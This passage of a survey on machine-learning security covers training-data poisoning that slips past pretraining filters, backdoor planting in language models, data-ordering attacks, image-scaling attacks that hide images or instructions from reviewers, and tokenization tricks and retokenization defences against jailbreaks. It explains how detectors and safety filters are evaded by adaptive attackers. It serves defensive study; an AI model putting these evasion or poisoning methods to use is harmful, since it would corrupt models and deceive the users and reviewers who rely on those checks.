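These rules can be easy to satisfy. When Zhang and colleagues added a full stop to the end of each paragraph of nonsensical tarpit text, the share that survived filtering rose from 16.4% to 91.9%, presumably because common filters discard lines without closing punctuation. They also ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters for StarCoder2, a coding model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code.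 The six language models that the researchers tried would not have been good substitutes for the reviewers, because their verdicts often differed.

Other filters are small models trained to recognize good writing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds together. They considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming anyone, they replaced real comments in pages from Common Crawl with their own, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

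| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Removing duplicates made no difference. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters slightly more often (7.2% versus 5.5%), so the filtering results depended mostly on the rest of the page.

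Graf and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place that many. But an attacker can see which pages have comments, and about 4% of attempts on those pages succeed, so 6,300 would be enough. Running the public filters on each page beforehand would presumably reduce the number further. However, the calculation assumes the attacker can post in every comment system, although some probably require an account and moderators delete spam.

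Changing a model's opinions probably takes many more comments than planting a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text containing comments that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models' preferences shifted clearly. The smallest share of comments they tested was 0.001% of the training text, or roughly 10,000 comments for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights. Later training on clean conversations removed much of the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in one with 709 million weights.

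These filters catch some poison. A public quality classifier rated every poisoned document in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, but the documents were not designed to look natural, so this is weak evidence about an attacker who tries to get past a filter. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), openly harmful examples mostly got low scores, while harmful examples that looked benign overlapped with ordinary good data. Selecting for quality reduced the amount of poison but did not reliably prevent the damage.

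A strict filter can concentrate what it lets through. If a developer keeps only the top-scoring 5% of pages, each page that passes makes up 20 times as large a share of the data as before. *Gaperon* (2025) found this effect with leaked exam questions from AI benchmarks, which the widely used DCLM classifier ranked very highly. The project's own classifier gave them little advantage. Nobody had planted these questions as an attack, but a poisoner could imitate their style. There is still little published evidence on attackers who optimize text against a particular quality classifier.

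### Removing outliers

The evidence is much better for an older kind of filter, which removes examples that look statistically unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them on simple linear classifiers, such as spam detectors. The filters discard examples that

- lie far from the average of their class,
- lie far from that average along the line joining the two classes,
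- fit a trained model badly,
- do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- lie far from their nearest neighbours.

The attacker may add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data, and the defender then discards the most unusual 5% of each class. Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples and $F$ the set of examples that the filter accepts. The attacker solves

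$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F} \; L(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

The attacker looks for examples that pass the filter and make the trained model, $\hat\theta$, as wrong as possible on the test data. Because the filter is published, the attacker knows exactly how extreme those examples can be. If a filter discards everything more than 3 units from an average of 2, a poisoned example at 4.9 will pass.

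A filter based on neighbours has a different weakness. If it discards any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away, six nearly identical poisoned examples will pass, however strange they are, because each has the other five close by. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the classifiers they studied and under mild conditions on the filter, copies of two examples, one per class, can have the same effect as any more varied set, so clustering the poisoned examples need not weaken the attack.

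Searching for the best poison directly is slow, because every change to the poison requires retraining the model. In a faster method, the attacker first picks a bad model that is plausible given the clean data, then looks for poison that would make training produce it. On Enron, a collection of emails for testing spam filters, this method took 27 seconds to reach 17% error, while the direct method took 286 minutes.

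The strongest attack raised the error rate on Enron from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. These are the results against whichever of the five filters worked best, so the attacker did not need to know which one the defender had chosen. But even with knowledge of the filters, the direct method made almost no difference on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, probably because the two classes are so far apart that poisoned data able to pass the filters cannot do much harm.

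This attacker's knowledge included the clean training data and the test set. Koh and colleagues also tested attacks in which the defender used a different training algorithm or error measure from the one the attacker expected. These attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter that removes badly fitting examples caught much more of the poison than before. Which examples fit badly depends on the model, so an attacker who is wrong about the model will also misjudge what this filter removes. The researchers suggest that attackers leave a wider safety margin.

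### Shuffling

The order of the examples matters because each one changes the model that the next one acts on. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the current example. The examples 8 and 0, in that order, move the weight to 4 and then to 2. In the opposite order, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 4. In a real training run with small steps, these effects mostly average out, as long as the order is random.

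*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can reduce a model's accuracy by changing only the order of its training examples. The attacker trains a surrogate model alongside the victim's, uses it to estimate which examples are hard for the victim's model, and orders the examples based on those estimates, without altering any of them. A ResNet-18 image classifier normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Rearranging whole batches, the small groups of examples on which a model trains, reduced accuracy to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker rearranged examples among the batches, accuracy never exceeded 31%, a level the model reached only during the first pass through the data, before the attack began.

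An attacker who can repeat or omit examples can also plant a backdoor with clean data. The attacker picks ordinary pictures that push the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned ones would. The backdoor worked on 91% of pictures with the trigger if the attacker could see the victim's model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning.

All of this requires the attacker to control the order, for instance through malicious code in the storage system or the program that draws the samples. An outsider who can only predict the order, perhaps because the random number generator is weak, cannot change it, and Shumailov and colleagues did not test whether prediction alone would be useful. A developer who records the random seed can recompute the intended order and notice any departure from it.

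### A public rule that limits each record

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built a defence on a rule that the attacker may know completely, so developers do not need to hide it or make it random. A hash function assigns each training record to one of $k$ partitions. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, and the remainder after dividing by $k$ gives the partition. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition and combines their predictions on each new input by vote.

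Suppose there are 100 partitions, and 60 classifiers label a picture "cat" while 40 label it "dog". Adding or deleting one training record changes the contents of one partition, so it can change at most one vote. The worst case is a switch from cat to dog, which reduces the lead by two. After $r$ additions or deletions, cat still has at least $60 - r$ votes and dog has at most $40 + r$. Cat is certain to win as long as

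$$60 - r > 40 + r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < 10$$

With $r = 10$, the vote could be tied at 50 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the result is safe against 10 additions or deletions if cat has the lower number, and against 9 if dog does. Altering a record counts as a deletion plus an addition and may affect two partitions, so the guarantee covers five altered records in the first case and four in the second.

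An attacker who knows the hash can easily adjust a picture's pixels to send it to any partition, but this does not break the guarantee. Ten poisoned pictures in one partition can change only one vote, and the guarantee is calculated for the worst case, in which they go to ten different partitions and change all ten votes. Keeping the hash secret would add nothing to the proof, because the protection comes from limiting each record's influence.

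The proof relies on determinism. If adding a record to one partition changed the training order or random seed in another, it might also change the vote of the classifier trained on that other partition. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records within each partition and fix the seeds. A related method, bagging, trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's guarantees are only probabilistic. The same paper points out that the partition guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger does not work without poisoned training data.

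This lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The fourth column below gives the number of additions or deletions that at least half of the test images can withstand.

| Dataset | Training images | Partitions | Tolerated changes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
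| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

The method works well for digits, which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples. It is hard to recommend for CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier is more accurate, at about 90%. Using more partitions on CIFAR-10 reduced the tolerance, because the individual classifiers became so inaccurate that they rarely agreed by a wide margin.

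*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each record contribute to several classifiers in a fixed pattern. There may not be much more to gain, because according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's unproved conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

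This defense would be difficult to apply to large language models, because a developer with 100 partitions would have to train 100 models, each on 1% of the text, and run all of them to answer a question. The guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of poisoned records, and one person with automated commenting software can supply thousands.

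## Image downscaling before a model sees the picture

A hash or a human reviewer checks a picture at its uploaded size, but an image model usually receives a much smaller copy. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined nine popular models in *Seeing is Not Believing*, each of which accepted only one picture size. The classifier VGG19 takes 224 by 224 pixels. Nvidia's sample models for self-driving cars took 200 by 66, a size that none of the cameras Nvidia recommended for them produced. A developer could retrain a model for larger pictures, but shrinking them is much easier. Newer models are less strict about size, though Trail of Bits points out that the systems around them may still shrink large uploads.

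### Which pixels count

Suppose a program reduces a row of eight pixels to two. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, and the scaling method determines the weights. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one old pixel and ignores the rest. Bilinear scaling picks a point in the row and averages the pixels on either side of it, giving more weight to the closer one. Area scaling divides the row into equal blocks and averages every pixel in each block.

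In this example, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and all eight pixels start at 200, a light grey. An attacker wants the two new pixels to be black. In row A, the attacker changes pixels 1 and 5 to black, giving (0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200). In row B, the attacker changes pixels 2, 3, 6 and 7 to black, giving (200, 0, 0, 200, 200, 0, 0, 200).

| Method | Weights on pixels 1–4 (and again on 5–8) | Pixels used | Row A becomes | Row B becomes |
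|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 8 | (0, 0) | (200, 200) |
| Bilinear | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 4 of 8 | (200, 200) | (0, 0) |
| Area | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 8 of 8 | (150, 150) | (100, 100) |

With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker controls the whole result by changing a quarter of the row. With area scaling, the attacker must make all eight pixels black to get two black pixels, which leaves nothing hidden. Which pixels affect the result depends on the software. The table uses TensorFlow's pixel positions for nearest-neighbour scaling and those of OpenCV, a popular imaging library, for bilinear scaling.

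A real picture shrinks in two directions, so the ignored share grows quickly. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit on the share $r$ of pixels that affect the result:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

Here $\beta_h$ and $\beta_v$ are the scaling ratios, the old width and height divided by the new ones. The kernel widths, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_v$, are the number of old pixels that each average spans in each direction. Shrinking a picture from 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to 224 by 224 gives a ratio of 5 in both directions. At that ratio, nearest-neighbour scaling, which has a kernel width of 1, uses at most 4% of the pixels. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, bilinear scaling has a width of 2 and uses at most 16%, and bicubic scaling has a width of 4 and uses at most 64%. Area scaling widens its kernel to match the ratio, so it always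 uses every pixel.

An attacker who chooses the picture's size can push the share of pixels used well below these limits. When the ratio is an odd whole number, each of OpenCV's sampling points lands exactly on a pixel, and its bilinear and bicubic methods then use only that pixel. At the example's ratio of 5, both would use only 4% of the picture. TensorFlow does the same at any whole-number ratio.

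### A sheep that shrinks into a wolf

Xiao and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack, which makes a picture turn into a different one when a program shrinks it. The attacker starts with a full-size picture $S$ and a small target picture $T$, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other:

$$\min_\Delta \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

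The attack requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The attacker needs no surrogate because the scaling procedure is public, and standard optimization software handles the procedure easily because it consists only of weighted sums. This requirement does not depend on the model, so a picture of a sheep that shrinks into a wolf will work on any model that receives it at the same size through the same scaling method. The attack worked against the default scaling methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks for building models.

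Commercial image-recognition services do not reveal their scaling settings, so the researchers searched for them among 600 combinations of 100 possible sizes and six scaling methods. Each test upload hid four pictures, each visible only under a different combination, so 150 uploads covered all 600 in a few minutes. The researchers then hid a sheep in 935 pictures of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and the three Chinese ones said they were fixing it.

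Quiring and colleagues found in 2020 that an attacker can easily control the shrunken picture with almost any scaling method. Keeping the change invisible at full size is harder, and depends on how the scaling ratio compares with the kernel width. The researchers showed attacked pictures to 36 people, who missed the hidden picture in most cases with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5, but always noticed it with the bilinear and bicubic methods of Pillow, another imaging library.

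The scaling methods have the same names in all three libraries, but Pillow widens the kernel as the downscaling ratio $\beta$ grows, so its bilinear method spans $2\beta$ pixels instead of 2. A developer therefore cannot tell from the name "bilinear" whether a program is safe. An attacker can raise the ratio by supplying a larger picture, but this does not help against a kernel that widens with the ratio.

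### Poisoned pictures that pass review

Most ways of poisoning image data leave marks that a person could see. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used downscaling to hide these marks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, and the model's software shrank them back to their original size for training.

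In one test, researchers planted a backdoor by adding a black square to the corner of some training pictures and mislabeling them. Poisoning 5% of the data made the backdoor almost perfectly reliable, and hiding the square so that it appeared only after downscaling did not make the backdoor less reliable. Some odd noise remained in the corner, which a careful reviewer might notice.

The other test needed no false labels. The attacker picks a photograph, such as one of a dog, and blends it at 30% strength into many pictures of cats. A model trained on them learns to call that particular dog a cat. Normally a faint dog is visible in each picture, but the scaling attack spread the change so thinly that Quiring and Rieck could not see it even on close inspection. The poisoning worked nearly as well as it did without the scaling attack. They did not test whether independent reviewers would notice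 the change, but a reviewer would see an ordinary cat with the correct label and have little reason for suspicion.

### Detecting the attack

A simple test for tampering is to shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare it with the original. Xiao and colleagues suggested comparing histograms, which count how many pixels have each level of brightness. With a false alarm rate of 1%, this caught 94.5% of Quiring and Rieck's blended pictures, but it could not reliably find the hidden square, which changes too little of the picture. Quiring and Rieck then adjusted the hidden pictures so that the histograms matched. The test then caught far fewer of the blended pictures too, and the change only slightly weakened the attack.

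Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three detectors of image-scaling attacks and reported 99.9% accuracy, or 99.8% when they tuned the detectors without examples of the attack. One detector relied on the regular grid formed by the altered pixels, which appears as bright peaks in a frequency spectrum (a measure of how strongly a picture repeats at different spacings). Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) retested this detector alone in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* and found that it did no better than guessing. Ordinary pictures can have such peaks too, for example if they show a car's radiator grille.

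The 2023 study improved on this by calculating where the peaks from a scaling attack must fall and looking only there. The table gives the accuracy of several detectors, averaged over different scaling methods. Half of the test pictures were clean, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small backdoor pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from the expected places | 100% | 81.0% |
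| Strength of the spectrum at the expected places | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Repair the pixels that count, then compare whole pictures | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrink, enlarge, then compare pixel by pixel | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Repair the pixels that count, then compare small patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |

The two frequency detectors look best here, but they did badly against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. Weakening the expected peaks reduced the strength detector's accuracy on small patterns from 87.1% to 48.5%, while the backdoor worked as often as before. When the attack hid a whole picture, the same method reduced accuracy to 63.1% but also lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 84%. Adding decoy peaks worked better for the attacker, reducing the distance detector's accuracy on whole pictures to 61.9% while the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the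 time.

Quiring and colleagues argue that the other detectors in the table should hold up better. For instance, enlarging a picture uses every pixel of the small version, so a hidden wolf has to reappear in the comparison. The argument is convincing for whole pictures, but they did not test it with new adaptive attacks. They also concede that an attacker might evade the patch detector by spreading a backdoor over several patches.

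### Closing the gap or hiding the settings

Area scaling removes the weakness in the scaling method, which detection leaves in place. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area scaling. One changed every pixel slightly, and the other changed as few pixels as possible by as much as necessary. Both always made the model give the attacker's answer, but the hidden picture was plainly visible at full size every time. The second attack usually had to change about half of the pixels, and never less than 28%. Starting from a picture that already resembled the target did not help enough to hide the attack. Area scaling is slower than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur details that a model needs. It also leaves faint traces of an ordinary attack, which sometimes cause a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted.

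A developer who has to keep a vulnerable method can repair each picture before downscaling it. The repair replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the method will also use. In row A, this restores both black pixels to 200. The repair stopped every ordinary attack. The model gave the same answer as without the attack for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures, and its answer stayed the same for at least 98.9% of clean ones. Kim and colleagues object that such repairs reduce picture quality, but the 98.9% figure suggests that the loss rarely matters to a classifier. Attackers who adapted to the repair had to change about 40% of the neighbours before they made progress, and changing even 20% left obvious marks.

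A faster version of the repair picks a neighbouring pixel at random instead of calculating the median. It recovered the original answer for 88% to 98% of attacked pictures. An attacker does not have to guess the random choices, because setting 40% of each neighbourhood to the desired value would produce that value in about 40% of the repaired pixels. The defence works because the attacker has to deface so much of the picture, not because the randomness makes the number of possible results enormous.

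Choosing the scaling method at random for each picture only hides the configuration. If a service picked one of the six methods in Xiao and colleagues' test, a picture prepared for one of them would still work about one time in six, and the attacker could keep uploading. The attacker could also prepare a picture for more than one method. At a ratio of 8, OpenCV's nearest-neighbour and bilinear methods together use at most 5 of every 64 pixels. At a ratio of 5, choosing at random between OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods would achieve nothing, because both copy the same source pixel for each output pixel. Any method that uses every pixel would be safe on its own, so choosing among such methods at random would be unnecessary.

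Xiao and colleagues proposed deleting random rows or columns before scaling so that the attacker cannot know which pixels will count. This is more promising because it allows many more possibilities, but they did not test it, and the scaling method would still ignore most of the picture.

Showing the user the downscaled picture lets them inspect what the model receives. This closes the gap between validation and deployment, though it does not repair the scaling method. Reviewers of training data could likewise inspect pictures at the size used for training. A preview does not help in an automated system where nobody looks at it.

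In August 2025, Trail of Bits reported hidden-instruction attacks that worked on several production AI systems, including Google's Gemini. According to the market-news site AllMind, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arises when users turn off safeguards and is not a vulnerability in the default configuration. Google's reply covers what an assistant may do after reading a hidden instruction, but not the mismatch between the picture the user sees and the one the model receives.

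Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, which removes the weakness completely but is inconvenient for a service that accepts photographs from any camera. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user a preview of the result. In every case, it recommends that the user confirm before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. It advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling method, whereas the 2020 analysis recommends area scaling. The extra caution seems reasonable for models that can read, because the 2020 tests tried to hide whole photographs from people, and hiding a line of text might need much smaller changes.

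## Tokenization and the alternative splits of the same text

Unlike downscaling, which discards most of a picture, tokenization loses nothing, since joining the tokens recovers the exact text. It can still affect a model's behaviour, because a language model receives each token as a number and cannot directly see the letters inside it. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *StochasTok* that "book" is number 3092 in GPT-4o's vocabulary and "cook" is number 171691, so the numbers don't show that the words differ by one letter.

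### One word, seven splits

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build a vocabulary, BPE starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough, and records the merges in order. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts with single characters or bytes again and applies the recorded merges, earliest first.

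Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned four merges, in this order: e+r, l+a, t+er and la+ter. It processes the word "later" like this:

l-a-t-e-r → l-a-t-er → la-t-er → la-ter → later

By default, the tokenizer encodes "later" as a single token, which is its canonical tokenization. The smaller tokens stay in the vocabulary, so six other sequences, called non-canonical tokenizations, spell the same word: la-ter, la-t-er, la-t-e-r, l-a-ter, l-a-t-er and l-a-t-e-r. The number of possible tokenizations grows very quickly with the length of the text. Ten words with seven splits each have 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million.

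Developers run the same deterministic tokenizer over all their training text, so a model trains almost entirely on canonical splits. Any other split of the same text keeps its meaning but is unfamiliar to the model. Such splits can arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) note in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that people sometimes trim or replace a model's vocabulary after training, to make the model more efficient or adapt it to another language. The same text may then split differently.

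### How well models cope

Models can keep most of their performance when text is split in unfamiliar ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave random splits to three models tuned to follow instructions. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

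Models without instruction tuning failed badly. Given a question split into characters, one began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues attribute this to models treating the odd splits as misspellings. A model that only continues text would then imitate the supposed mistakes, while an instruction-tuned one would reply in its own style.

Some unfamiliar splits even help the model. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

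These tests were mostly in English, so they overstate how well models handle alternative splits. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages and found that random splits reduced accuracy by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, relative to each model's normal accuracy. The models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when the random splits were about as long as the canonical ones, so extra length does not explain most of it.

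### What an outsider can work out in advance

Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection and rare in the second becomes an under-trained token, which the model has hardly seen. BPE also keeps the fragments it merges into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", which seldom appears except as part of the username "TheNitromeFan".

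*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find such tokens automatically in models with public weights. In many models, a token's input weights change substantially only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, they stay close to zero or shrink towards it, so an outsider can rank the whole vocabulary by the size of these weights. Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. For OLMo, this found 175 tokens that the model could hardly reproduce, compared with 191 when they checked nearly the whole vocabulary. In most models, they confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. Among the tokens checked, GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model share the same training data, had ten under-trained tokens, while GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200.

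The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite user reports of similar faults in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Each model failed at least one task on between 12% and 20% of its tokens. This test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, since a model may miscount the letters in a token it knows well. But some of the failures would matter to users. One model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly identified it as an icon library when the name had a space in it.

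Splitting a faulty token differently can repair it. Tang and colleagues tested several splits for each faulty token and substituted the best one whenever the token appeared. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average and left all other tokens unchanged. Undoing only the last merge fixed just 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried it.

A safety filter is often a separate, smaller model, and it may split text differently from the model it protects. If both tokenizers are public, an outsider can also compare how they split a text. The filter might receive "la-ter" where the model receives "later". This is harmless if both have learned the word, but an unusual spelling might break up a word for the filter and leave it recognizable to the model. The filter would then approve a text that it interprets differently from the model, which is another validation–deployment gap. Using one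 tokenizer for both would remove this mismatch, though the two models could still interpret the same tokens differently.

### Who can choose the split

Someone who runs an open model can give it any sequence of tokens. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, emphasizes that hosted services usually accept only text and tokenize it themselves. If an attacker types "later" and wants the model to receive the two tokens "la" and "ter", the model will receive the single token "later" instead. The service also adds its own markers around the message, and these may merge with the attacker's characters.

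Some attacks that researchers find by searching through tokens therefore cannot be carried out by typing. The toolbox checks for this by tokenizing the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 runs of one attack method, it rejected 2% more candidates than earlier tools, which checked the attacker's part separately. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the earlier checks could not be produced by typing.

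An attacker limited to text can type a string that produces an under-trained token, or exploit a mismatch between a filter and its model, but normally cannot choose a non-canonical split. Ghosh and Jyothi cite evidence, so far only in English, that chosen splits can get past a model's safeguards. The danger seems greatest for a service that accepts tokens directly, because an attacker who has the model's weights could retrain the model instead.

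### Random splits during training

Researchers first randomized tokenization to improve models, not to secure them. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) made the tokenizer ignore each available merge at every step with a set probability, usually 10%. If the toy tokenizer reaches la-t-er and ignores t+er, it stops there because no other merge is available. They used random splits only to train their translation models, and standard BPE to run them. This improved translation, usually more so on misspelled text. For German to English, it raised BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations, by 1.5 points on clean text and 2.3 on text with artificial spelling mistakes.

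StochasTok, Sims and colleagues' method, works in the opposite direction. It tokenizes the text normally, then repeatedly splits a random token into two smaller ones, so "later" might become la-ter and then la-t-er. By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens. A small model trained this way learned letter puzzles almost perfectly and did about as well as an ordinary model on standard benchmarks. Another learned addition and was nearly always right however the researchers split the question, including in three ways it had not seen in training.

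In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this indifference also protects against an attacker. They trained a model with 50 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned several larger ones, including a Llama model with one billion weights. Their main test was Sims and colleagues' set of letter puzzles, such as picking which of four words contains a certain letter most often.

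They also corrected a bias in StochasTok, which produces some splits more often than others and cannot produce some at all. For example, it cannot split "revolution" into re-vol-ution, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Their alternative, Uniform-K, samples with equal probability from all splits of a text that have a given number of extra breaks.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama answered 94.0% of the puzzles correctly with canonical splits, but its accuracy was 29.8 percentage points lower with random splits. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K at one extra break for every two tokens, it scored 96.2% with canonical splits and 0.6 points lower with random ones. At one extra break for every ten tokens, accuracy fell by 4.8 points with Uniform-K and 11.7 points with StochasTok.

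Random splits are a mild test, because an attacker would look for the worst one. Steger and colleagues used a search that repeatedly tries nearby splits and keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer. The search reduced the ordinary Llama's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, while the best Uniform-K model still scored 69.6%. It used each trained model's own scores, so the result already accounts for an attacker with full access to the defended model.

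The smallest model's accuracy on CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling words and replacing letters, shows how much the stage of training matters (see table). Starting the search from a random split made the attack stronger.

| Random splits used in | Canonical split | Search from the canonical split | Search from a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 62% | 7% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 74% | 43% | 38% |
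| Pre-training only | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| Both stages | 86% | 71% | 67% |

Randomly split examples in the prompt can help even without changing the model's weights. Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model five solved puzzles before each question. Under attack, the model scored 18.8% when the puzzles had canonical splits and 51.0% when they had random splits from a uniform version of StochasTok.

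Random splits in pre-training worsened performance on ordinary text. With one extra break for every two tokens, the small model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Its accuracy fell from 37.8% to 33.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 61% on COPA, a test of cause and effect. This happened partly because the model also learns to write text in unusual splits. Sims and colleagues probably saw no such loss because they used far fewer breaks. Fine-tuning can avoid much of the problem by randomizing the splits in the questions and keeping the canonical splits in the answers.

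Letter puzzles are a favourable test, since smaller tokens reveal the letters that the model has to count. Ghosh and Jyothi's results on science questions are less encouraging. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English questions, using up to 30 differently split copies of each. Average accuracy across the 27 languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative gap between the two was almost unchanged, at 8.5% before and 8.6% after. Training on 30 identical copies of each question gave 81.2% with canonical splits and 73.7% with random ones, so most of the improvement came from repetition. The method made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to the split, although Ghosh and Jyothi call it an effective mitigation. Steger and colleagues had 10,000 training questions and a much narrower task, which may explain why they did better.

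### Random splits at inference

Randomizing how text is split into tokens during training can make a model insensitive to the split, so it can later run with an ordinary public tokenizer. Randomizing at inference makes the split unpredictable without changing the model, which might still disrupt an attack text that depends on a particular sequence of tokens.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this defence, called retokenization, on three older models. The attacker adds a nonsense string to a harmful request to make the model comply, and the defender ignores 40% of the merges at random. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

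| Model | Attack, canonical | Attack, random | No attack, canonical | No attack, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence helped two of the models, but about half of the attacks on them still worked. Falcon rarely refused anything, so the defence had little to protect. Vicuna also became slightly more willing to answer plain harmful requests, presumably because it had learned to refuse them only in their canonical form. On ordinary requests, Vicuna's answer-quality score fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

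Ignoring fewer merges would reduce the drawbacks but also change the splits less. Steger and colleagues tokenized one sentence 50,000 times. Ignoring 10% of the merges added an average of 0.75 breaks, and sometimes none, while ignoring half added 22.

The 2023 tests included an attack meant to be adaptive, made of single characters that the tokenizer could not split further. Against the defence, it succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco, no better than the original attack. But the researchers had prepared it with random splitting switched off. They did not test an attack optimized for average success over many random splits, an approach known as expectation over transformation. Steger and colleagues also did not test randomness at inference as a defence.

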